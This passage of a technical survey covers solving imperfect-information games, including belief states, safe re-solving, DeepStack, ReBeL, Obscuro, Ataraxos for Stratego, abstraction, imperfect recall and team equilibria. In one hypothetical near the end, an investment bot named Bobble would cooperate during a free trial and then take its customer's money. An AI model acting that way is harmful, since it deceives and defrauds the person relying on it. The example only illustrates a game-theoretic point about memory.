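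Their smallest example has two members. Both see one public bit, each sees one private bit, and each then chooses between two actions. Each member can see four possible pairs of bits and so has 2^4 = 16 strategies, which gives the team 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. A coordinator who has seen the public bit only has to compare 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions. Doing this for both values of the public bit takes 32 comparisons instead of 256.

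When the team acts repeatedly, the coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, and a solver can work backward over the coordinator's beliefs. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that researchers had already used variations of this method for special cases, such as teams that share information after a delay. The method needs much more computation when members have a lot of private information. A member with three actions and 52 possible private cards has 3^52 ≈ 6 × 10^24 deterministic prescriptions.

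A coordinator can choose everyone's strategy and so always knows how to update the belief. Players with different interests choose their own strategies, and backward induction then becomes circular. In the bluffing game, a solver would start with player 2's reply to a bet. Player 2 should call if the probability of the strong card is below 3/4 and fold if it is above. But this probability depends on x, which the solver has yet to find:

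- If x is below 1/3, the probability is above 3/4 and player 2 folds. Player 1 should then bluff every time.
- If x is above 1/3, player 2 calls. Player 1 should then never bluff.
- If x is exactly 1/3, player 2 is indifferent. Player 1 is willing to bluff a third of the time only if player 2 calls with probability 2/3, because a bluff then earns 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as folding.

Only the last case is an equilibrium, and the solver has to find the bluffing probability, the belief and the reply together.

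*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) identifies games without this problem. If the observer's beliefs don't depend on the players' past strategies, a solver can compute the beliefs first and then work backward, solving a one-round game with hidden information for each belief. This condition holds, for example, when all observations and moves become public after one step. With longer delays it can fail, because a move can reveal something about an observation that is still private.

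Economists call this *signalling*. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, extended the backward method to games with signalling. They restrict each player to strategies that depend only on the public belief and the player's current private information, much as Markov strategies depend only on the payoff-relevant state. Their method finds strategies and beliefs together at each step, but they proved only for some games that such an equilibrium exists.

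Two-player zero-sum games are easier. Their values change with the beliefs in a regular way, so methods such as counterfactual regret minimisation still work.

### Solving part of a game again

As the coin game showed, the probabilities determine the value of the rest of a zero-sum game but not always how to play it. Suppose player 2 has solved the bluffing game, forgets the strategy, and has to decide again after a bet. The observer's probability for the strong card is 3/4, and player 2 loses one coin on average whether folding or calling. A solver that uses only the belief might therefore recommend always folding. Player 1 could then bluff every time and win one coin in every game, instead of an average of 1/3.

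Player 2 can avoid this by storing what player 1 would earn with each card in equilibrium. This is 5/3 with the strong card and −1 with the weak one. When solving the rest of the game again, player 2 looks for a calling probability c that gives player 1 no more than these amounts:

- With the strong card, a bet earns 2 if player 2 calls and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + c. This must not exceed 5/3, so c ≤ 2/3.
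- With the weak card, a bet earns −2 if player 2 calls and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 3c. This must not exceed −1, so c ≥ 2/3.

Together, the limits recover the equilibrium strategy, c = 2/3. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling introduced the general method in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013). They proved that re-solving part of a game this way never increases a strategy's *exploitability*, the amount a perfect opponent could gain against it. Researchers call methods with this guarantee *safe*. A program can therefore discard its strategy for the later parts of a game and recompute each part when needed, which saves a great deal of memory.

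### DeepStack

In 2017, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, in *DeepStack*, built a program that plays heads-up no-limit hold'em in this way without ever computing a complete strategy. It solves part of the game again each time it has to act, uses the result for one move, and discards it. Between moves, it keeps the public cards and bets and two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, given its own play so far. The other gives a limit on what the opponent can earn with each hand. It updates them as follows:

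1. After its own move, DeepStack updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's limits with the values it has just computed for that move.
2. After chance reveals a card, it sets the probability of hands that contain the card to zero and takes the limits for that card from its last calculation.
3. After the opponent's move, it changes nothing.

The third rule means that DeepStack doesn't have to guess how the opponent chooses bets. The limits protect it whatever hand the opponent holds.

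Like a chess program, DeepStack estimates values where its limited search stops. In poker, one number per position is not enough, because a hand's value depends on which hands both players are likely to hold. A neural network therefore takes the pot size, the public cards and the probability of each hand for both players, and estimates a value for every hand of each player. These probabilities change in every iteration of the calculation, so the program must run the network again each time. The developers trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations, which they had solved beforehand.

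Looking four actions ahead reduces the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which leaves about 10 million decision points, few enough to solve in under five seconds on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability is at most k₁e + k₂/√T, where e is a bound on the error of the network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of regret minimisation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. This guarantee doesn't cover the program that actually played, because that program ignores most bet sizes.

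DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 0.492 big blinds per hand. Professionals consider a margin of 0.05 sizeable. Eleven players finished the full 3,000 hands, and after correction for luck, DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Separately, a program with access to DeepStack's move probabilities tried to exploit it by looking one step ahead, and lost. The same approach won over three big blinds per hand against four leading programs that had solved a simplified version of poker in advance. The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a more sophisticated opponent might still exploit DeepStack.

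### ReBeL

Training a network on random situations is inefficient because most of them would never occur in sensible play. ReBeL, presented by Brown and colleagues in 2020, learns by playing against itself. From the current public belief state, it uses its network to solve a limited part of the game and adds the resulting values to the training data. It then moves to one of the states at the edge of the search and repeats the process until the game ends. In a game without hidden information, this becomes an algorithm similar to AlphaZero. In a simplified poker game, the self-trained network led to strategies about as good as 125 rounds of regret minimisation on the whole game, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

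ReBeL also makes its search safe without storing limits for the opponent. During play, it picks a round of regret minimisation at random, acts on that round's strategy and assumes that the opponent does too. The random choice makes ReBeL's play match the average strategy, which approaches an equilibrium. In the bluffing game, a program's strategy could be to always call in two thirds of the rounds and always fold in the rest. An opponent who doesn't know which round the program picked faces a calling probability of 2/3.

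Brown and colleagues proved that this approximates an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game if the network's values are accurate enough. ReBeL won 0.165 big blinds per hand against the professional Dong Kim over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. It used far less poker knowledge than earlier programs and never took more than five seconds per decision. Generating the training data used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each.

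The main limitation of public belief states is their size. ReBeL's networks take as input a probability for every private situation that the public events allow. In hold'em, that is only 1,326 hands per player. Brown and colleagues named reconnaissance chess, in which players see only small parts of the board, as a game with too many possible situations to list. Newer programs for such games therefore search without public belief states.

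### When the hidden situations are too many to list

The next table compares the hidden information in five games. In *fog-of-war chess*, players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or can move to, and win by capturing the king. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type is revealed only in battle. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. *Dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) gives the figures for chess, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives those for the last three games.

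| Game | Hidden possibilities |
|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em | 1,326 hands per player, at most 1.6 million pairs of hands |
| Fog-of-war chess | often a million positions that one player cannot rule out, sometimes a billion |
| *Dou dizhu* | more than 3 × 10^24 deals |
| Hanabi, five players | more than 5 × 10^27 deals |
| Stratego | more than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces |

A public belief state for Stratego would need a probability for each possible arrangement of each player's pieces. At four bytes per probability, the list for one player would fill about 2 × 10^20 drives of 20 terabytes.

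Finding even one history that fits the public events can also be hard. Suppose chance secretly sets the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and the players learn only that the formula is true. Constructing a history that fits this announcement requires finding values that make the formula true, which is NP-hard. The task is often easier in real games. In trick-taking card games, a program can start with one deal that fits the play so far and repeatedly change it at random to produce other possible deals without listing them all.

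### Fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, a program can usually list the positions that it cannot rule out. But a public belief state also has to include every position that the opponent could not rule out if one of these were the real position, every position that the program could not rule out if one of those were, and so on. The resulting set can contain 10^18 positions. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after two moves per side, that look completely different but belong to the same set because nine steps of "I think that you think" connect them.

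Their program, Obscuro, ignores the longer chains. It proceeds as follows on each turn:

1. It updates its list of all positions that fit what it has seen, usually at most a million, and picks up to a few hundred at random.
2. It combines them with the search tree from its last turn. It leaves out a position if it can deduce that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out.
3. It runs a variant of CFR+ on this small game while extending the promising lines. Stockfish 14 estimates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.
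4. When time runs out, it draws its move from at most three of the moves with the highest probability.

The positions left out in step 2 can matter in theory, so the method isn't always safe. In practice, though, Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 1.2% of the time. Unlike most earlier programs that beat top players by searching, Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

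Zhang and Sandholm also replaced Stockfish's estimates with a simple count of pieces and visible squares. This version scored only about 18% against the full program, but 55% against the earlier program, which used a chess engine's evaluation. Good estimates therefore matter a lot, but the new search is an improvement even without them.

### Stratego

In Stratego, a program cannot even list the arrangements of pieces that fit its observations. In 2022, DeepMind announced DeepNash, a program that played without any game-tree search. It learned a strategy by playing 5.5 billion games against itself and chose its moves directly from a neural network. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a top-three ranking on the Gravon website. It also quotes Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, who expected DeepNash to do very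 well at the World Championship.

Sokota and colleagues give a less favourable account. They point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. In demonstration games at the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it.

Their own program, Ataraxos, brings search back. It samples arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces instead of calculating a probability for each of the 10^33 possible ones. A neural network, trained by self-play, guesses the pieces' types one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account. A complete arrangement takes at most 40 guesses, and likelier arrangements come up more often.

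Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements and plays out each candidate move from them, using its move network for both sides. In the match version, it played 1,000 continuations of 40 single moves each, which took about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor. It estimates the value of the position at the end of each continuation and averages the estimates for each candidate. Then it raises the probabilities of moves with higher averages, with penalties that keep the new probabilities close to the original ones, and draws its move from the new probabilities.

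The penalties are essential because moves that do well against the program's own network may do badly against other opponents. The table compares versions of the program on the Elo scale.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has moved at random | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

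Similar penalties during training keep the strategies from cycling in response to each other, as they do in the coin game. The developers gradually weakened the penalties, because strong ones keep learning stable but later limit the program's improvement.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. If the games were independent and wins and losses were equally likely, the chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be 17/65,536, or about 0.03%. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he could look for its weaknesses from one game to the next. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* (AtaraxosAI) contains the games of the match, and *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that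 the research appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

Training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. They proposed a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

The same methods set new records for programs in Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, so they aren't limited to games with two opposed players. Programs using them also beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. The move network alone beat Niemeijer at Barrage by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search added, the margin grew to 31 to 14, with five draws, although Niemeijer had by then had 50 games to study the network's style.

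Sampling gives up some of what a public belief state provides. The sampled arrangements are realistic only if the opponent plays roughly like Ataraxos. Match results also don't put an upper bound on how much a perfect opponent could win, whereas the calculations for limit hold'em do. More computing time helps only up to a point, because the search imitates a single step of training. Sokota and colleagues suggest that Obscuro's approach, which can keep improving a strategy as it searches, might remove this limit.

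## Deliberate forgetting: coarser games and imperfect recall

DeepStack and Ataraxos search again at every move instead of solving the whole game. An older approach replaces the game with a smaller one, called an *abstraction*, before play starts. The abstraction treats different situations or moves of the original as the same. Most abstractions lose something that matters, so they are approximate reductions. Many also make players forget what they once knew, which shrinks the game much further but removes the guarantees of the usual solution methods.

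### Shrink, solve, carry back

There are two ways to make a game smaller, as Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) explain in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*. One is to merge information sets, so that a player must act the same way in situations that the full game lets them tell apart. The other is to remove moves, such as most of the possible bet sizes. Either way, the method has three steps:

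1. Shrink the game by merging information sets, removing moves, or both.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game, usually an approximate one, for example by regret minimisation.
3. Carry the strategy back. In each situation of the full game, look up the group it belongs to and use the probabilities for that group.

Removing moves makes the third step harder, because the opponent can still make the moves that the small game leaves out. Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and the small game allows bets of 2 and 4, but the opponent bets 3. One rule treats the bet as the allowed size closest to it in ratio, which here is 4, because 4/3 ≈ 1.33 is smaller than 3/2 = 1.5. The program then records 8 chips in the pot instead of 7, and an opponent can cause such errors deliberately by betting sizes that the small game leaves out.

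Some merging is exact. Before any shared cards appear in hold'em, the suits are interchangeable, so the 1,326 possible two-card hands fall into 169 kinds: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit, and 78 in different suits. Gilpin and Sandholm proved in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games* (2007) that any Nash equilibrium of a game shrunk this way converts easily into one of the original game. Their theorem covers any number of players, but requires that everyone see all the moves and that the hidden signals, such as cards, have a ranking. A program called GameShrink finds all such merges.

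Exact merging doesn't shrink large games enough. It reduced limit hold'em by a factor of only 23, and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) gives this low compression as the reason for moving to approximate grouping. Poker programmers therefore put hands of similar strength into the same group, or "bucket". The average chance of winning is a poor measure of similarity. Suppose one hand will have a 50% chance of winning whatever cards come, while another will have 90% or 10%, with equal probability. Both average 50%, but players should play them differently. The average of the *squared* chance distinguishes them, since it is 0.25 for the first hand and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for the second.

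### Why a finer grouping can be worse

A finer abstraction resembles the full game more closely. Waugh and colleagues tested whether it therefore gives a better strategy in Leduc hold'em, a six-card research game small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In the simplified versions, players have only partial information about their private card and see only whether the shared card pairs it. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win from player 1's strategy, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

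| Player 1 knows about the private card | Player 2 knows about the private card | Exploitability of player 1's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| full game | full game | 0 |
| its rank | full game | 55.2 |
| King or not | full game | 69.0 |
| nothing | full game | 219.3 |
| King or not | King or not | 272.2 |
| its rank | its rank | 359.9 |
| full game | its rank | 491.0 |
| nothing | nothing | 755.8 |

Letting both players tell a Jack from a Queen raises the exploitability of player 1's strategy from 272.2 to 359.9. It rises further when player 1 has full information and player 2 stays restricted. Removing bet sizes has similar effects. In a no-limit version where players can only go all-in, the strategy loses up to 238.0. Also allowing a pot-sized bet raises this maximum loss to 373.3, while adding two more sizes lowers it to 94.0.

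A one-round game from the same paper shows the cause. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and the entries are player 1's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, player 1 should play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 16/3 ≈ 5.33. Suppose the small game leaves player 2 only a and b. Playing B with any probability of at least 5/8, including 8/9, then guarantees 7 in the small game. Even the worst of these strategies guarantees 3.75 in the full game.

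Adding column c to the small game gives player 1 a lower payoff from B, so player 1's only equilibrium strategy there becomes playing B with probability 6/11. In the full game, player 2 can answer with d, which the small game still leaves out. Column d gives player 1 a lower payoff from A and holds player 1 to 36/11 ≈ 3.27.

Giving player 1 more moves in the coarser game can also do harm. If that game has only B for player 1 and only c for player 2, player 1 plays B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If we add A, the solver chooses it because it earns 8 against c, but in the full game player 2 can play d, and then A earns 0.

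A single-player problem has no opponent whose missing moves could mislead the solver. Refining the abstraction adds strategies and removes none, so the best available strategy cannot get worse. Waugh and colleagues proved the same for two-player zero-sum games if the abstraction simplifies only one player's side. The first four rows of the table follow this rule. But keeping the opponent's side in full usually leaves a game too large to solve.

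Exploitability also depends on which equilibrium the solver happens to find, because a small game can have many. In one of the Leduc games, the solver found a strategy with an exploitability of 345.7, while the best equilibrium of the same game had 232.9. But a finer game can give a more exploitable strategy even if the best equilibrium is chosen each time. With the two groupings above, the finer game's best strategy has an exploitability of 357.7, against 272.2 for the coarser one.

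In the annual computer poker competitions of the time, the program that had solved the largest abstract game usually won. So refinement often helps in practice, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. Waugh and colleagues expected similar failures in full-sized poker because they had found theirs in a natural game with ordinary groupings, without looking for special cases.

### Forgetting on purpose

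The abstractions in the Leduc experiments had perfect recall, which takes up a lot of space in longer games. Suppose a poker program sorts hands into eight groups in each of four betting rounds. For each sequence of bets, a player who remembers every group can have 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 sequences of groups by the last round, while a player who remembers only the current group has just eight possibilities. With m groups per round, forgetting the earlier groups reduces the m^r combinations over r rounds to m, and the solver can use the saved space to describe the current hand more precisely.

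In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues compared the two uses of space in two-player hold'em. One program sorted hands into eight groups per round and remembered the earlier groups. Another, about the same size, forgot the earlier groups and used 64 groups on the second round, 512 on the third and 4,096 on the fourth. In no-limit hold'em, the second program won by 327 thousandths of a small bet per hand. It also won by 134 against a program that remembered its earlier groups and had about five times as many information sets. The margin of error was at most 64.

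In limit hold'em, the two programs of equal size performed equally well. The researchers suggest that precise knowledge of the current hand matters more in no-limit because a player may have to decide whether to call an all-in bet. In limit, forgetting helped once they used the freed space to describe the shared cards, which indicate how likely the opponent is to hold a strong hand. Their programs won two events at the 2008 computer poker competition.

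Abstractions that discard all earlier information can forget too much. Two hands may be equally strong now even though one was much stronger earlier. *KrwEmd* (2025) criticises such abstractions and revises them to use some of the earlier information.

### What forgetting breaks

A game has *imperfect recall* if some player forgets what they once knew or did. Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues give a small zero-sum game that shows what can go wrong. Player 1 picks left or right, and player 2 sees the choice. Player 2 can then abstain and lose 1, or play on. If player 2 plays on, they forget the choice and must guess it, winning 2 for a correct guess and losing 10 for a wrong one.

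Player 2 has two safe plans. One is to play on only after left and always answer "left", and the other is to do the same with right. If player 2 tosses a coin before the game to choose between them, half the time they win 2 and half the time they lose 1, which averages 0.5 whatever player 1 does. This is a *mixed strategy*, which randomises once over complete plans. But player 2 has to remember the result of the coin toss.

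A *behaviour strategy* randomises separately at each information set. Suppose player 2 answers "left" with probability a. Playing on after left earns 2a − 10(1 − a) = 12a − 10 on average, which beats abstaining only if a is above 3/4. Playing on after right earns 2 − 12a on average, which beats abstaining only if a is below 1/4. Since a cannot meet both conditions, player 2 can guarantee no more than −1. Player 1 can hold player 2 to 0.5 by choosing left and right with equal probability, but no lower. In a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game these two values are equal, so this game has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

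With perfect recall, mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent, as Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. Without it, researchers must choose between them. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats behaviour strategies as the natural choice, because a mixed strategy requires memory that the player doesn't have.

Solving games with imperfect recall is also NP-hard, even with a single player, as Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992. The reason is the same as in the earlier game where chance picks a clause of a logical formula. A player who forgets which clause was picked must treat each variable the same way in every clause, so a certain win requires values that make every clause true.

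Counterfactual regret minimisation loses its guarantee as well. It values an information set as if the player had tried to reach it, but if two different moves lead there, it is unclear which counts as trying. Averaging strategies can also fail. If we average the probabilities of player 2's two safe plans at each information set, player 2 plays on half the time and then answers at random. This loses 2.5 per game on average, although each plan earns 0.5 against a player 1 who picks at random.

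These problems matter less in poker, because the designers of the small game care about the original game, where nobody forgets. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that the designers can decide what the players forget, and that they choose relatively harmless forms of forgetting so that the small game remains easy to solve.

### Bounds on the error

Several papers define forms of forgetting that limit the resulting error. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) showed that regret minimisation still works in some imperfect-recall games and has bounded error in a wider class. Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, extended this class and proved bounds that hold for any solving method.

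Suppose an abstraction merges two information sets, I and J. Their bound requires a one-to-one matching between the complete plays through I and those through J. In the small game, matched plays must contain the same moves by the other players and the same moves by the player in question from I or J onwards. The error then depends on three differences between the matched parts:

- the payoffs, which the user may first multiply by a constant, since scaling all payoffs doesn't change the best play;
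- the probabilities of later chance moves;
- the probabilities of the different histories within I and J, as far as chance determines them.

In the 2012 result, the payoff error could grow in proportion to the number of information sets in the whole game. Kroer and Sandholm's bound depends instead on how many information sets a player can reach in one play. A player who chooses between two moves 20 times can have about a million information sets but reaches only 20 of them in one play.

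The bound also helps in choosing which information sets to merge. If merging affects only one stage of the game, finding the best grouping is a clustering problem in which the distance between two information sets is the error that merging them adds. When payoffs have the same scale throughout, a known algorithm finds a grouping with an error at most twice the minimum. In tests on a small poker game played with dice, the bound was up to about 100 times the remaining regret.

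The matching condition is strict, and strong poker abstractions don't satisfy it. Kroer and Sandholm's *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* later gave an exact formula for the error that doesn't need the condition. It applies to any number of players and also covers approximate equilibria of the small game. But the formula can be evaluated only for a particular strategy, so it cannot certify an abstraction in advance.

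They also showed that bounds based only on payoffs and chance probabilities must fail for some games. In one example, chance secretly picks one of four cases with equal probability. Player 1 sees the case and can stop the game or continue. If the game continues, player 2 must guess "left" or "right", winning 1 from player 1 if correct and losing 1 if wrong.

| Case | Player 2's payoff if player 1 stops | Correct guess |
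|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | right |
| 2 | +0.02 | left |
| 3 | +0.02 | right |
| 4 | −0.02 | left |

In the full game, player 2 knows whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. The abstraction merges these two information sets, whose payoffs and probabilities look identical. In one equilibrium of the small game, player 2 guesses at random. Player 1 then loses nothing on average by continuing, so player 1 stops in cases 1 and 4 and continues in cases 2 and 3. Player 2 loses 0.01 per game.

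In the full game, player 2 can do better against this player 1. If player 2 has to guess in the first pair of cases, it must be case 2, so player 2 answers "left". In the second pair, it must be case 3, so player 2 answers "right". This raises player 2's payoff by 0.5 to 0.49, even though the merged parts had identical payoffs. The matching condition rules out this merge because player 1's earlier moves differ between the matched plays.

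### Forgetting only one's own moves

It is easy to plan for a forgetful player who has *A-loss recall*, meaning that everything they forget can be traced to forgetting their own moves. Formally, for any two histories in one of the player's information sets, either the player's own sequences of moves are the same, or they first differ at an information set where the player chose different moves.

In a one-player game, a player with A-loss recall can do as well as one who remembers everything. Suppose we restore the player's memory and find the best plan that doesn't randomise. At any information set of the original game, any two of the forgotten sequences contain different moves at some earlier information set, so at most one of them fits the plan. The player can therefore deduce the forgotten moves from the plan. A solver can find this plan in polynomial time.

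In a two-player zero-sum game against an opponent with A-loss recall, a player with perfect recall can find the best strategy in polynomial time, because the opponent's best reply never needs to randomise. If the player looking for the best strategy is the forgetful one, the problem is NP-hard. That player may have to randomise, and can't infer the result of a forgotten random choice from their plan.

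Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extended the class of easy games. In their main example, a die shows 0, 1 or 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. They win by choosing the same side if the number is even and different sides if it is odd. Alice and Bob have the same goal, so we can regard them as one player who forgets between turns. In every version of the game below, the best they can do is win two times out of three, by choosing the same side.

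- If neither sees the die or the other's coin, the combined player forgets only their own first move. This is A-loss recall.
- If Alice learns whether the die shows 2 and Bob learns nothing, the combined player knows something about the die and then forgets it. This is not A-loss recall. But neither sees the other's choice, so they could equally well choose in the opposite order. If Bob goes first, the combined player forgets only Bob's move, and the game has A-loss recall.
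- If Bob sees Alice's coin but not the die, changing the order doesn't work.

Reordering is legitimate because the probability of a play is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Gimbert and colleagues showed that a program can check whether reordering works and then solve the game, both in polynomial time.

They also proved that every game has an equivalent with A-loss recall, unless some player forgets whether they have already been at the current decision. Their algorithm finds the smallest such equivalent, but this can be exponentially larger than the original. Some growth of this kind is expected, because a polynomial-time conversion would give a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem. A solver can therefore work on the original game, which is smaller but hard to solve, or on the equivalent, which can be much larger but is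 easy to solve for its size.

### How much memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures what a player loses by forgetting. The *value of recall* is the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. Perfect recall here restores everything the player once knew or did, and nothing else. In one of the paper's single-player games, the best payoff is 2/3 without memory and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall is 9/4. Seeing a chance move that was hidden all along would raise the payoff to 2, but the value of recall excludes that gain because the player never had that information.

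In single-player games, they traced all losses to two sources. The first is *absent-mindedness*, where a player can reach the same information set more than once in a single play. In their example, Lenny must choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to win 1, but his memory is reset before each choice. He therefore has to choose left with the same probability p every time, and he wins with probability p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2^(−n). With perfect recall he always wins, so the value of recall is 2^n, or 1,024 for ten rounds.

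When forgetful players randomise separately at each information set, their average payoff is a polynomial in their move probabilities. *Sum-of-squares* methods find an upper bound on a polynomial by writing the bound minus the polynomial as a sum of squares, which is never negative. With two rounds, Lenny wins with probability p(1 − p). Since 1/4 − p(1 − p) = (p − 1/2)², this probability is at most 1/4, and p = 1/2 achieves it.

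The second source is chance. Dory sees chance pick one of n options with equal probability and must name the option twice, but she has forgotten it by the second time. She always gets the first answer right and gets the second right with probability only 1/n, so her value of recall is n. She forgets something about the outside world, so no plan made in advance can tell her what it was.

Without absent-mindedness or chance moves, forgetting doesn't reduce the payoff a single player can achieve, because the player can work out the past from a fixed plan. When both are present, Berker and colleagues bound the loss by the product of two numbers computable from the game tree, one for absent-mindedness and one for chance moves. Computing the value of recall exactly is NP-hard. Choosing which memories to restore when only a limited number can be restored is also NP-hard, even for a program that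 could look up optimal strategies in a single step.

In games with several players, memory can even be harmful. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot, Bobble, that handles money for a customer called Alice. Alice first decides whether to use the service, which begins with a free trial followed by a real investment. Bobble can cooperate or cheat at each stage. If it cheats in the trial, Alice finds out and leaves with a small compensation, but if it cheats after the trial, it takes her money.

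Suppose Bobble earns nothing if it is exposed in the trial, 2 if it cooperates throughout and 3 if it runs away with the money. If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, it must cheat with the same probability p at both stages. It then earns (1 − p) × [3p + 2(1 − p)] = (1 − p)(2 + p) on average, which is highest at p = 0, so Bobble always cooperates. Alice therefore trusts it, and both profit. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice would foresee this and leave, and both would earn less.

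Berker and colleagues prove that both players' payoffs with recall can be an arbitrarily small fraction of their payoffs without it. A single player could ignore unwanted memories, but Alice has no reason to believe that Bobble would ignore them. Limiting the number of states in a finite machine can similarly make cooperation credible, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

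### Teams as forgetful players

Alice and Bob's coin game is an example of a general equivalence between a team and a single forgetful player. Bridge partners, for instance, see different cards and cannot freely share what they know. If we regard them as one player, that player forgets one partner's cards whenever the other acts. Methods for forgetful players therefore also work for teams.

Mixed strategies make sense for a team playing against another team, because its members can choose a plan at random together before the game. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, convert such a game into a *belief game* between two players with perfect recall. In effect, each team gets a coordinator like the one in the common-information approach, who tracks which histories remain possible and tells the members what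 to do in each situation they might face. Any standard method for two-player zero-sum games can then solve the belief game.

The belief game can be much larger than the original. It has on the order of b^(dk) histories, where b is the maximum number of moves at each turn, d is the number of turns, and k measures how much the members' information differs. But the coordinator often reaches the same set of possibilities by different routes, so Carminati and colleagues merge these cases into a network, much as a transposition table in chess merges move orders that lead to the same position. If the original game has N histories, the network's size is on the order of N × (b + 1)^(k+1).

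For b = 3, d = 10 and k = 4, the formula for the belief game gives 3^40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19. The original game has at most 88,573 histories, so the formula for the network, whose exponent no longer multiplies k by the depth d, gives at most about 91 million. Carminati and colleagues adapted counterfactual regret minimisation to such networks. In their experiments, the adapted algorithm was much faster than earlier methods when the members' information differed little.

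They argued that no method could avoid the dependence on b altogether, but this argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The method requires players to know how many moves have been made, which excludes absent-mindedness. The problem is still hard if both sides forget. With mixed strategies, finding the strategy with the best guarantee is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. With behaviour strategies, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which contains Δ₂ᵖ and which most theorists believe is larger. So agreeing on a random plan in advance, which can raise a team's payoff as in the left-or-right game, probably also makes the best strategy easier to compute.
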